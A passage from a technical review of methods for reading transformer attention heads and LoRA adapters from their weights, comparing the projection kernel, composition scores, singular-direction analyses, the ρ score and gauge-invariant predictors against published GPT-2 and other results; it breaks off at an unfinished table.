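which lies between 0 and 1. The other two scores follow the same pattern.

To compare this with the kernel, write u_j for the output directions of the earlier matrix and σ_j for its singular values. For the later matrix, write v′_i for the input directions and σ′_i for the singular values. Then

kernel = Σᵢⱼ (v′ᵢᵀuⱼ)²,

composition score² = Σᵢⱼ σ′ᵢ² σⱼ² (v′ᵢᵀuⱼ)² / (Σᵢ σ′ᵢ² · Σⱼ σⱼ²).

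Both add up squared cosines between what one head writes and what the other reads, but only the composition score weights them by strength.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* objects to the composition score mainly because of this weighting. Among the pairs with the highest composition scores, the largest 10 to 100 of the 4,096 terms usually account for most of the total, while the projection kernel's terms fall off more gradually.

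A second objection to the composition score is that it changes when an invertible matrix and its inverse are inserted between the two products. The kernel changes too, unless the matrix is a rotation times a scaling, because the insertion changes the basis of the residual stream and both measures use that stream's inner product. Changing the head factors is a different operation, and it leaves the composition score unchanged because the score uses only the QK and OV products. Gauge invariance therefore gives no reason to prefer one measure over the other.

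The researchers also found that the composition score for values tends to fall as the norms in its denominator rise, with a rank correlation of −0.386. This is only weak evidence that the score is faulty, because multiplying either matrix by a constant doesn't change the score.

Their last objection is stronger. Preprocessing steps such as folding normalization gains into the weights leave the network's function unchanged but affect both measures. For each measure, the researchers took the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each of queries, keys and values, before and after preprocessing, and counted how many of these 60 pairs included a head whose role is known. The count fell from 42 to 41 with the kernel and from 20 to 9 with the composition score. The kernel is not invariant to this preprocessing, but in practice it was much less sensitive to it than the composition score.

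Over all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, the two measures mostly agree.

| Later head's input | Rank correlation, all pairs | Rank correlation, pairs in the top 3% of either measure |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.885 | −0.251 |
| Keys | 0.844 | −0.110 |
| Values | 0.866 | 0.186 |

The researchers conclude that the measures behave differently among high scores. Part of the drop in correlation comes from the selection itself, which discards every pair that is low on both measures. For two normally distributed scores with an overall correlation near 0.87, selecting the top 3 percent of either one lowers the correlation to about 0.2, close to the observed values. The negative correlations for queries and keys, however, point to a real disagreement between the measures.

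### Recovering known pairs of heads

Testing which measure finds real connections requires heads whose roles are already known. The researchers used the indirect object identification task, in which a model completes sentences such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to". Earlier work traced how the smallest GPT-2 does this. Some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice, S-Inhibition Heads steer later heads away from the repeated name, and Name Mover Heads copy the other name. Previous Token Heads, which attend to the preceding token, and Induction Heads, which continue a repeated sequence, are also involved. The researchers measured attention patterns themselves and adjusted some of the earlier labels, after which 36 of the 144 heads had a label.

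For queries, the kernel gave high scores to the connections from the S-Inhibition Head L8H10 (layer 8, head 10, both counted from zero) to the Name Mover Head L9H6 and two backup Name Mover Heads, as the known circuit predicts. These connections were missing from the top 20 composition scores. For keys, the kernel linked the Previous Token Heads L4H11 and L5H6 to Induction Heads.

In a small two-layer, attention-only model, the kernel for keys was large for only two pairs of heads, each linking one of the two main Previous Token Heads to the leading Induction Head. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs and gave more weight to unrelated pairs.

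But the kernel also misses known connections. The links from Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads to the keys of the S-Inhibition Heads score low, and none are among the 30 highest-scoring pairs.

The next table counts labeled heads among the 60 highest-scoring pairs. The last row shows the expected result for randomly chosen pairs when a quarter of the heads have labels.

| Measure | Pairs with two labeled heads | Pairs with at least one | Different heads involved |
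|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 18 | 42 | 52 |
| Composition score | 3 | 20 | 46 |
| Simple composition score | 5 | 26 | 51 |
| Linear CKA | 22 | 51 | 24 |
| Procrustes similarity | 19 | 47 | 31 |
| Random pairs | about 4 | about 26 | |

By this count the composition score does no better than chance, and the kernel does far better. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity do better still, even though neither can detect a connection between two heads. The relevant factor of each head is a matrix W whose columns lie in the residual stream, and both measures depend on W only through WᵀW, the inner products between its columns. Rotating one head's subspace to a different part of the residual stream leaves WᵀW unchanged, so neither measure depends on whether the two heads share any direction. Both also depend on the gauge, and for any pair of heads, some choice of factors makes both equal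 exactly 1. The simple composition score, which multiplies the two factors directly, depends on the gauge too.

The success of linear CKA and Procrustes similarity probably comes from the benchmark. Both put most of their top pairs among a small set of heads in late layers, where the name-moving heads are. A measure that favors late heads will therefore find many labeled heads even if it detects no connections.

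The main evaluation has the same weakness, because it also tests only whether high-scoring pairs contain labeled heads. Its metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over queries, keys and values. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly 0.25 for the smallest GPT-2.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
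| Composition score | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Simple composition score | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Linear CKA | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |

The kernel has the highest average in all three models, whereas linear CKA and Procrustes similarity do well only in GPT-2. This consistency is better evidence for the kernel than the GPT-2 results alone. But for connections to a later head's values, at least one other measure scores higher than the kernel in every model. In GPT-2, Procrustes similarity scores 0.428 on these connections and the kernel scores 0.289.

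The researchers also tested whether heads with the same role use similar subspaces. For each role, they ranked all 10,296 pairs of heads by the similarity of their query, key, value or output matrices, and checked whether pairs in which both heads had that role came first. Such pairs are rare, with only 15 among the Induction Heads, so scores are generally low. The kernel averaged 0.047 and the composition score 0.013, but results varied widely between roles. For key matrices, the kernel scored 0.685 on Induction Heads, compared with 0.066 for the composition score. On Previous Token Heads, the kernel scored 0.010 and the composition score 0.111.

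All three models have fewer than a billion parameters. Grouped-query attention, which is common in larger models, complicates the method because heads that share a key matrix have the same key subspace and so tie. The analysis also leaves out feed-forward layers, through which one head can affect another indirectly.

### A head that looks like a hub

In the diagram of top-scoring pairs for GPT-2, many connections run through L4H7. To quantify this, the researchers found, for each earlier head, the later head whose value subspace overlaps most with what the earlier head writes. They then added up the kernels each later head received from these matches. L4H7 had the highest total and also ranked first in the corresponding count of outgoing connections to later heads' keys.

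This pattern in the weights led the researchers to suspect that L4H7 copies information forward, so they measured its attention on random token sequences. The head often attends to the token it is processing, which makes it what they call an Identity Head. This independent measurement only partly supports their hypothesis, since L4H7 gives its own token an average attention weight of 0.358, compared with 0.966 for L0H3, the strongest Identity Head.

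It is also unclear what the hub does. The residual stream carries every head's output to all later layers, so later heads can read those outputs without L4H7. The researchers acknowledge that they have not separated L4H7's contribution from this direct route.

High overlap on both sides does not even show that information passes through the head. Suppose an earlier head writes only along e₁, a later head reads only along e₃, and the head between them has one of these OV matrices:

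N₁ = e₃e₁ᵀ + e₄e₂ᵀ or N₂ = e₄e₁ᵀ + e₃e₂ᵀ.

N₁ and N₂ both read the plane of e₁ and e₂ and write to the plane of e₃ and e₄, so their kernels with the two neighbors are the same. But N₁ maps e₁ to e₃, which the later head reads, while N₂ maps e₁ to e₄, which it does not. The subspaces don't distinguish N₁ from N₂ because they don't show which input maps to which output. The composition score between two heads doesn't show this either, because its formula includes neither what the earlier head reads nor what the later head writes. Multiplying the OV matrix by the input and output directions on either side does show it.

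### Weak directions and words

Equal weighting fully counts a direction even if a head barely uses it. Let an earlier head have the OV matrix 3e₁e₁ᵀ + 0.001e₂e₂ᵀ. One later head reads e₁ and e₃ with strength 1, and another reads e₂ and e₃ with strength 1. The kernel is 1 in both cases, since each later head shares one direction with the earlier one. The composition scores are 0.71 and 0.0002, because the head that reads e₁ receives a signal 3,000 times stronger. The researchers checked that the factors of GPT-2 have close to full rank, but full rank only excludes singular values of zero. The threshold recommended earlier for weak directions helps here. One can also report both measures and examine the pairs of heads on which they disagree.

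*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) shows how much the weighting matters. They trained 16-layer networks on images of digits and measured how similar the weight matrices of adjacent layers are by comparing their input-side singular directions. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and about 0.05 is chance.

| Network with residual connections | Leading direction only | All directions, weighted by squared singular value |
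|---|---|---|
| ReLU activation, no normalization | 0.959 | 0.249 |
| Normalization, no activation | 0.665 | 0.315 |

The first network's layers are more similar by one measure, and the second network's are more similar by the other. The weighted measure also compares directions in order, the first with the first, the second with the second and so on, so two nearly tied directions that swap places count as a mismatch. Principal angles avoid this problem because they match directions by how well they align.

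Jeong and colleagues also explain that comparing directions across layers makes sense when each residual branch contains a nonlinear function, because the layers then have to share one set of coordinates, up to a change that applies to all of them. In a purely linear network, even one with residual connections, each layer's coordinates can change separately without affecting the network's output.

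A projector can also relate a subspace to individual words. GPT-2 has a vector for each token in its vocabulary that determines how strongly the residual stream promotes that token as the next one. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* centers these vectors, scales them to length 1 and projects them onto the subspace that each head writes to. The longest projections belong to personal pronouns for L9H4, to punctuation marks for L8H5 and often to political terms for L10H6. A head could raise the probability of these words, but it might also lower it, because the subspace contains no information about the sign or strength of the head's effect. Averaging the heads' actual effects on token probabilities over a large collection of web text gave no meaningful interpretation, partly because most passages had nothing to do with a given head's words.

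## Reading attention heads from their weight products

Unlike the factor subspaces, the QK and OV products determine whether a head promotes or suppresses a word and which inputs make it do so. But they have hundreds of thousands of entries, so one has to extract a readable summary and then check it against what the head does on real text.

### Copying heads and eigenvalues

Some heads raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. Elhage and colleagues introduced a test for this copying, based on the eigenvalues of the matrix

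M = W_U W_O W_V W_E.

W_E contains the residual-stream vector of each token in the vocabulary. W_U turns a residual-stream vector into logits, the scores that softmax converts into next-token probabilities. Column t of M therefore lists how much each logit changes when the head attends fully to token t. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* explains the test using an eigenvector v, which represents a mixture of tokens and satisfies Mv = λv. If λ is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the same mixture.

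In GPT-2, M has about 50,000 rows and columns, but its rank is at most 64. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O, just as BA and AB share theirs, and these eigenvalues do not depend on the choice of factors.

The eigenvalues add up to the trace of M, which is the sum of every token's effect on its own logit. A positive sum therefore means that the head copies on average, if all vocabulary tokens count equally. Individual tokens can behave differently. For a vocabulary of two tokens, let

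M = [[4, 3], [−2, −1]].

The eigenvalues are 2 and 1, but attending to the second token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the first token's logit by 3.

Adding the same number to every entry in a column of M also changes the trace, even though it shifts all logits equally and so doesn't affect the softmax output. Subtracting each column's average before taking the trace avoids this. Even then, M describes only the head's direct effect on the output, leaving out the final normalization and anything that later layers do with the copied token.

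### Word lists from singular directions

Singular directions split a head's output into parts. Let x be the attention-weighted average of the inputs. With the OV matrix written as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, the head adds

σ₁(v₁ᵀx)u₁ + … + σᵣ(vᵣᵀx)uᵣ

to the residual stream. Only the numbers vᵀx depend on the input. Each u is fixed, and so is W_U u, its effect on the logits. The tokens with the largest entries in W_U u make up a word list for that direction. The most negative entries give a second list, since vᵀx can have either sign.

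Millidge and Black (2022) found that many such lists are coherent. In one late head of GPT-2 medium, separate directions gave lists of words about writing, recordings and social media. In another head, they found words for fire and ice at opposite ends of a direction. Random matrices gave no coherent lists. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) cites the work for showing that singular vectors of OV matrices and feed-forward weights are interpretable, though not those of QK matrices.

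One reader objected that directions are arbitrary when their singular values are nearly equal, as many seemed to be in the published plot. The reply was that the plot's scale had hidden the gaps, and a new plot showed the values falling steadily, with none very close to its neighbors. Another reader pointed out that latent semantic analysis, an old text-search method, gets coherent word lists by decomposing a table of how often each word occurs in each document. Coherent lists may therefore reflect which words occur together and reveal little about a network's computation.

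Other studies removed directions to test their effect. In a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing the "fire" direction lowered that word's probability more than removing other directions did. But removing a direction from a single head rarely changed the model's overall behavior, probably because other layers perform similar functions.

### Which directions make up an attention score

The same decomposition splits an attention score into r terms:

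x_iᵀMx_j = Σ_k σ_k (x_iᵀu_k)(v_kᵀx_j),

where M is now the QK matrix. Franco and Crovella studied these terms in the smallest GPT-2 on the indirect object identification task, using 256 prompts. They included the biases by adding a constant coordinate to each input.

The method treats the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. Suppose the terms are 9, 4, 2, 1.5, −1 and −2. The last three add up to −1.5, and including the 2 would make the sum positive, so the signal is 9, 4 and 2. When a head put more than half of its attention on one token, the signal usually had 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. The signal also had few terms on unrelated text.

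Low counts are weaker evidence of sparsity than they seem, because the rule tends to keep few terms even when there is no sparsity. If the 64 terms were independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, the rule would keep about four when their total was one standard deviation above zero and about nine when the total was two above.

The same directions recur from prompt to prompt, which is more informative. The S-Inhibition Head L8H6 consistently uses about six. The Previous Token Head L4H11 mostly uses one, which fits a head that only has to recognize adjacent positions. The Duplicate Token Head L3H0 uses many, as expected if it compares whole tokens. For the Name Mover Head L9H9, Franco and Crovella took the 12 most frequent directions and measured the length of each token vector's projection onto the subspace they span on the key side. This length cleanly separated names from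 other words.

The directions a head uses depend on the input and are not necessarily those with the largest singular values. When the head is not attending to a token, a different small set of directions accounts for the score. So the weights give the possible signals, but we need inputs to find out which of them matter.

### Tracing signals back to earlier heads

Franco and Crovella then searched for the heads that write these signals. If an earlier head adds the vector o to the query token, its contribution to a later head is

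Σ √σ_k u_kᵀo,

where the sum covers only the signal directions. For the key token, v_k replaces u_k. The square root divides each singular value's effect equally between the query and key sides. They started from three Name Mover Heads, kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied 70 percent of the total contribution, and repeated the search from each of those heads.

Keeping only the most frequent connections left 21 heads. Earlier work on the task had identified 16 heads that such a trace could reach, and 11 of them were among the 21. A random choice of the same size from the same layers would include about three. The comparison slightly overstates the method's accuracy because the 16 include the three starting heads. The other ten heads could be errors or heads involved in the task that earlier work missed.

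When the calculation used all 64 directions instead of only the signal directions, many earlier heads seemed to contribute and most of the known connections disappeared. An earlier head almost always writes something into a later head's query or key subspace, so overlap alone does not identify the contributions that affect attention. The projection kernel and the composition score do not use inputs, so they cannot identify those contributions.

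The rule keeps only positive terms, although Franco and Crovella observe that large negative terms help determine when a head does not attend to a token. Their trace also leaves out feed-forward layers and any head that spreads its attention over many tokens.

### Masking singular directions

*Beyond Components* finds important directions by optimization. It decomposes the QK and OV matrices of every head in the smallest GPT-2, along with both matrices of each feed-forward layer, and gives each singular direction a mask value m between 0 and 1. For an OV matrix, the masked output is

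Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ(m_k x + (1 − m_k)x′).

The vector x′ comes from a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the original and has a different correct answer. A mask of 1 keeps the original input along that direction, and a mask of 0 replaces it with the corrupted one. For QK matrices, the mask only shrinks the direction. Training adjusts the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones while making the sum of the masks small.

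The three tasks tested were indirect object identification, completing a year that must be later than one already given in the sentence, and choosing "he" or "she" for a named person.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence from original | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |
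| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

KL divergence measures how far the masked model's probabilities are from the original model's. Exact match is apparently the share of prompts on which the two models give the same answer. The results support the method most strongly for pronouns. When the answer is a year, the two models agree on only a third of the prompts. Many different years are correct, so a changed answer can still be right, but without an accuracy figure one cannot tell how often it is.

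The learned masks also preserved predictions much better than keeping the same number of random directions or the directions with the largest singular values. A direction's singular value is therefore a poor guide to its importance for a task. Known indirect-object heads, especially the Name Movers, had higher mask values on average than other heads.

Removing 91 percent of the directions still leaves many to interpret. The decomposed matrices have about 37,000 directions, so about 3,200 would remain for indirect objects and 1,200 for pronouns. *Beyond Components* describes only a few of them.

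For the Name Mover Head L9H6, it assigns roles to three QK directions. The strongest responds to the first token of any text. The seventh clearly separates names from verbs, giving names an average score of +3.52 and verbs such as "went" or "gave" −4.44. The 28th is described as detecting names, but this label fits less well. "Kevin" scores 5.22 at the first mention and 2.07 at the second, and "the" scores 0.50, but "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, more than the second "Kevin".

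*Beyond Components* acknowledges that some directions remain hard to interpret. It also notes that the masks can scale the singular directions but not rotate them. If the useful direction lies halfway between two singular directions, the mask has to keep both.

### A strong direction with a mask near zero

One direction in the pronoun task shows that a direction's apparent importance depends on the choice of comparison. The leading OV direction of L11H7 has a singular value of 22.07, more than twice that of any other direction listed for this task. Its word list is clearly feminine: "herself", "Her", "her", "hers", "She". An analyst with only the weights would probably consider it central to choosing "she", but its learned mask is only 0.000013.

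The average of vᵀx is 0.755 on "he" prompts and 0.774 on "she" prompts, so this direction does not help distinguish them. The leading direction of L10H9 has a singular value of only 9.15, but its average changes from −0.273 on "he" prompts to 0.652 on "she" prompts, and its mask is 1.

A head can still use a direction whose mask is near zero. Multiplying 22.07 by the averages gives a contribution of about 17 on both kinds of prompt, compared with about 6 for L10H9 on "she" prompts. The mask can fall to zero because the corrupted prompt supplies nearly the same contribution. It measures whether the direction responds to the difference between the prompts, so it misses a constant push toward feminine words.

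Finding out what a direction does therefore requires running the model on text as well as examining its weights. The word list and singular value, which come from the weights alone, describe what the head could write. The size of vᵀx on real text shows how much it does write, and the change in vᵀx between contrasting prompts shows whether the direction helps distinguish them.

### ρ: how much a head can respond to position

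Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, tries to predict a head's role without any inputs. His score applies to models with rotary position encoding, where the matrix that determines attention scores changes with the distance between tokens. Let M_Δ be this matrix at distance Δ, so that M₀ = W_QᵀW_K. The score is

ρ = average over Δ of ‖M_Δ − M₀‖_F² / ‖M₀‖_F²,

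with Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. The distances double because the rotary frequencies are also spaced geometrically. Any change of factors that rotary encoding allows leaves each M_Δ unchanged, and hence ρ too.

Suppose a head of dimension 64 uses only one frequency plane, and that its two query rows are perpendicular and equally long, as are its two key rows. Each distance Δ then contributes 2 − 2cos(Δθ), where θ is the plane's angle per token. The average over distances up to 2,048 is about 2 in the fastest plane (θ = 1) and about 0.008 in the slowest plane of the usual design (θ ≈ 0.00013). A low ρ thus means that most of the head's strength lies in planes that barely rotate over the context.

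Bento compared ρ with an induction score, which measures how well each head continues repeated sequences of random tokens.

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads all within |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The negative sign makes sense, because an induction head matches tokens wherever they occur. But ρ only narrows the search for induction heads, since the lowest 30 percent of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads is still about 300 heads. The correlations also combine heads from all layers, so depth could explain part of the relationship if both quantities change through the network.

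Bento describes ρ as a measure of a head's capacity to use position, not its actual use of it. He proves that if ρ is zero, the attention score between two given vectors is the same at every distance tested. If ρ is high, the scores may still not vary with position on the text the head receives. Scores can also depend heavily on position when ρ is low but nonzero. For example, suppose M₀ = 10e₁e₁ᵀ and M_Δ − M₀ = e₂e₂ᵀ for every Δ in the average. Then ρ is only 0.01, but if the inputs vary only along e₂, the whole score comes from the part that depends on position.

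This also casts doubt on his conclusion that induction requires a low ρ. In the four models, strong induction heads tend to have low values, but this does not rule out a head with a high value doing the same job.

Bento also notes that shifting all of a query token's scores equally can change ρ, even though such a shift leaves the softmax output unchanged. Suppose every input has the same component along some direction b. Adding abᵀ to every M_Δ, for any vector a, then shifts all of a query's scores equally. This changes M₀ but not the difference M_Δ − M₀. If ‖M₀‖_F² and the average squared size of the difference are both 1, then ρ = 1. Adding a term abᵀ of norm 3 that is perpendicular to M₀ reduces ρ to 0.1 without affecting attention.

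So ρ does not depend on the choice of factors, but two heads that behave identically can have different values of ρ. Bento replies that weight decay discourages large weight components that do not affect the output. This may keep the distortion small, but it does not bound the distortion for any particular head. One could remove the common component before computing ρ, but estimating that component generally requires input data.

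Bento also tried using ρ to adapt Mistral-7B to longer texts with YaRN, a method that changes the rotary frequencies. He applied YaRN either to all heads or only to the half with the highest ρ. Changing half the heads gave a perplexity (lower is better) of 12.92 on short texts and 130.34 on longer ones, compared with 19.37 and 162.96 when all heads were changed. The unmodified model did better, at 7.63 and 5.44, because even the longer texts were within the length it already supports. The experiment did not test a random half of the heads, so changing half might have done less damage simply because fewer heads were changed.

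### More features than dimensions

A common objection to reading singular directions is that they cannot match all of a network's features one by one if the network uses superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving the features directions that are not quite perpendicular. A head has at most r singular directions, and these are always perpendicular.

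Consider three features in a plane, with unit vectors f₁, f₂ and f₃ that are 120 degrees apart. A head that copies all three equally has the matrix

f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ = 1.5 I

within that plane. Both singular values are 1.5, so any pair of perpendicular directions is a valid choice. The decomposition correctly reports that the head passes on the whole plane, but it contains no trace of the three features.

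Franco and Crovella suggest why singular directions may still be useful. Among matrices of rank 1 and norm 1, the one that gives the highest score to a query vector x and a key vector y is xyᵀ divided by the product of their lengths. If a head has to recognize several pairs, and the query vectors are perpendicular to one another and so are the key vectors, training could align one singular direction with each pair. In practice, the features relevant to a single task may be nearly perpendicular, even if the model's full set is not. A few singular directions would then describe each feature, and different combinations of directions could represent more than r features.

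They offer this as a hypothesis. The recurring sets of directions in their experiments are consistent with it, as is the later result by Franco and colleagues that singular directions matched the features used in toy models. If the hypothesis is right, one should usually read directions together in small groups. Each group depends on the task, so one cannot choose it from the weights alone.

### Connections that real inputs never use

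One can avoid singular directions by multiplying the product by known feature vectors on both sides. For a QK matrix M and token vectors e_s and e_t, e_sᵀMe_t is the score that token s gives token t. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such numbers virtual weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They are gauge-invariant, but many may have no useful role.

The reason is again a lack of dimensions. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four heads of dimension 64 and a residual stream of dimension 256. Its QK factors have 131,072 entries in total. Expanding them over 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions gives about 105 million virtual weights, so training cannot set each one separately. Some become large as a side effect of others, and Turner and colleagues call these interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

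Their clearest example is outside the heads, on the direct path from the current token to the output. When the current token is "IN", the largest virtual weight is on "utions" as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight only makes predictions worse. It has little effect because the contributions of other paths outweigh it.

The researchers measured a weight's effectiveness by how much it changed the model's output probabilities on real text, and its helpfulness by how much the loss rose when they removed it. They expanded the whole model into 331 million virtual weights, including those of the QK and OV products, and removed the least effective ones first.

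| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The model's loss is 3.38, while uniform guessing would give 8.32. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every level. Size is therefore an unreliable but somewhat useful guide to a connection's role. For example, the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text favored Chinese characters and punctuation, as expected.

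Reading one product alone can also mislead. Another feature responds to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive direct weights come from token positions. The OV path also carries position information to this feature, but with the opposite sign, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Neither contribution depends on the choice of factors, but either one alone suggests that the feature depends on position much more than it does.

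The model was still hard to read after filtering. In a random sample, 47.6 percent of the virtual weights reduced the loss on average, which implies more than 150 million such weights in the full expansion. Most helped only slightly, and Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43 percent of all virtual weights account for 90 percent of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million weights for a network with 2.9 million parameters. They conclude that removing interference will probably not be enough and that a better set of features is needed.

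### Testing a reading by intervention

A reading of the weights predicts what changing a particular signal should do. Franco and Crovella tested their connections by subtracting the part of an earlier head's output that lies in a later head's signal subspace, or by adding that part a second time. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of singular directions outside the signal.

Subtracting the signal made the model worse at identifying the indirect object for almost all the connections tested, and adding it improved performance. The interventions were small, with a cosine generally above 0.999 between the residual-stream vectors before and after, so it is unlikely that they simply disrupted the model.

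They also distinguished a local change, which affects only the input of one later head, from a global change, which can affect the inputs of all later heads. The difference matters because lowering a head's attention score does not always make the final answer worse. For some connections into L9H6, local subtraction lowered the attention score as predicted but improved the model's answers, so the connections had been interpreted correctly but wrongly assumed to help the task.

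*Beyond Components* tested its pronoun directions by replacing each vᵀx with its average on prompts for the opposite pronoun, then multiplying the resulting change by an amplification factor. The next table gives the share of the model's original "he" or "she" predictions that switched to the other pronoun.

| Amplification | "he" to "she" | "she" to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
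| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Such interventions flip pronouns with perfect accuracy, as *Beyond Components* claims, only when they are amplified. Without amplification, they reversed most "he" predictions but few "she" predictions. On "she" prompts, the correct logit's average advantage fell from 2.84 to 1.01, so the listed directions account for only part of the model's preference.

Results from amplified changes are weaker evidence about the model, because the researchers add the change directly to the final residual stream. Adding enough of a vector whose word list favors "she" will almost inevitably raise the logit of "she", whether or not the model normally uses that direction. The more informative test makes the change inside the head, so that later layers can respond to it, and keeps it at a size that occurs on real inputs.

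## Reading LoRA adapters from invariants and from raw factors

Researchers know the roles of only a few attention heads, so it is hard to measure how much a set of invariants reveals about a head's role. LoRA adapters are easier to study because researchers can train another network, the predictor, on thousands of them, as Putterman and colleagues did in the experiments described earlier. Training the predictor once on raw factors and once on gauge-invariant inputs shows how the choice of input affects its accuracy.

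Raw factors contain all the information in the invariants, since multiplying the factors gives the product. Putterman and colleagues prove that an ordinary network can approximate any continuous invariant function from the raw factors. But the network has to learn from a limited number of adapters that all factor pairs with the same product should give the same output. Building this rule into the predictor removes the need to learn it, as does converting every adapter to a canonical form first.

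### Predictors that respect GL(r)

Putterman and colleagues build the rule into a network called GL-net. Its layers turn a pair of factors into a smaller pair and are equivariant, which means that replacing (B, A) by (BG, G⁻¹A) at the input changes the output pair in the same way. A linear layer computes

B̃ = ΦB and Ã = AΨᵀ,

where training sets the matrices Φ and Ψ. They act on the outer side of each factor, while G acts on the inner side.

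There are no other equivariant linear layers, for two reasons:

1. Let G = cI, which multiplies B by c and divides A by c. Equivariance requires B̃ to grow by the factor c, so B̃ cannot contain any contribution from A.
2. Row i of B̃ is then a sum of terms b_j M_ij, where b_j is row j of B and M_ij is an r × r matrix. Equivariance requires M_ij to commute with every invertible G, and only multiples of the identity do. Each row of B̃ is therefore a weighted sum of rows of B, which is what ΦB computes. The same argument applies to A.

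GL-net's nonlinear step multiplies row i of B by a number computed from the sum of row i of BA, and column j of A by a number computed from the sum of column j of BA. These sums do not depend on G, so the step preserves equivariance, which applying a nonlinear function to every entry of B would break. At the end, the network multiplies its small factors together and passes the resulting matrix, roughly 32 × 32, to an ordinary predictor.

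In practice, one linear layer was often enough. With one layer, GL-net uses only ΦBAΨᵀ, a learned summary of the product BA. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, this summary has 1,024 entries instead of 589,824.

### The same predictions from different inputs

Putterman and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy that handles only rotations. They chose one adapter (B₀, A₀) as a template and rotated the inner dimension of every other adapter to match it, using the Q in O(r) that minimizes

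‖BQ − B₀‖_F² + ‖QᵀA − A₀‖_F².

If BᵀB₀ + AA₀ᵀ has the singular value decomposition XΣYᵀ, the solution is Q = XYᵀ. The aligned factors no longer depend on how the inner dimension was rotated, but multiplying B by c and dividing A by c still changes them.

The next table adds the raw factors, the aligned factors and GL-net to the earlier comparison, and includes the product for reference. All the results except GL-net's come from the same kind of plain network, given different inputs.

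| What the network had to predict | Raw factors | Aligned factors | Product | GL-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attributes of a celebrity | 72.4% | 87.2% | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| Which of ten image classes were in the training data | 49.6% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| How many of those classes there were | 20.9% | 35.2% | 31.6% | 46.8% |
| Which of 19 text sources were in the training data | 51.6% | 55.0% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
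| How well generated images match their prompts (variance explained) | 33.3% | 85.6% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Loss on validation data (variance explained) | 11.3% | 82.1% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy on science questions (variance explained) | 10.7% | 96.5% | 98.1% | 98.7% |

The predictor did worst on every task when it was given the raw factors. It predicted image classes no better than chance. When predicting the match between images and prompts, it had a mean squared error of 0.047 on its training adapters but 0.988 on new ones, about the same as always guessing the average. It had memorized features of the training factors that did not carry over.

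Alignment gives the clearest evidence that the gauge caused this failure. It only rotates the inner dimension, leaving the predictor and the number of inputs unchanged, yet it raises accuracy on the image classes from 49.6 to 87.8 percent. Rotations are only part of GL(r), but they are probably enough here because adapters trained by the same recipe have factors of similar size, which might not be true of adapters from mixed sources.

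GL-net's results also suggest that it predicts the number of classes by deciding on each class separately and then counting. Putterman and colleagues note that its accuracy is about what this method would give. If GL-net gets each of ten classes right 90.4 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the count is right about 46 percent of the time, close to the observed 46.8 percent. Predictions from the singular values reached 73.1 percent on this task, so they must use different information.

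### Canonical inputs

Han and colleagues give the predictor the singular value decomposition of each product, computed from the factors as described earlier. Their system, W2T, turns each triple (u, v, σ) into one token. Learned maps process u and v separately, and σ controls how strongly the result appears in the token. One transformer combines the r tokens of each weight matrix, and a second combines the results across matrices.

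They trained four main collections of adapters at rank 8. The image adapters modify Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the text adapters modify Llama-3.2-3B.

| Collection | Adapters | Training data for each adapter | What to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10,177 | 21 images of one person | 40 facial attributes |
| CUB | 11,788 | one photograph of a bird | 312 visual attributes |
| GoEmotions | 20,000 | one short text | 28 emotions |
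| ARC-Easy | 10,000 | a full set of science questions | test accuracy |

The comparison included GL-net and three encoders that take raw factors as input: a plain network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The first three columns of the next table give the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two give correlations between predicted and actual accuracy.

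| Predictor | CelebA | CUB | GoEmotions | ARC-Easy, linear correlation | ARC-Easy, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
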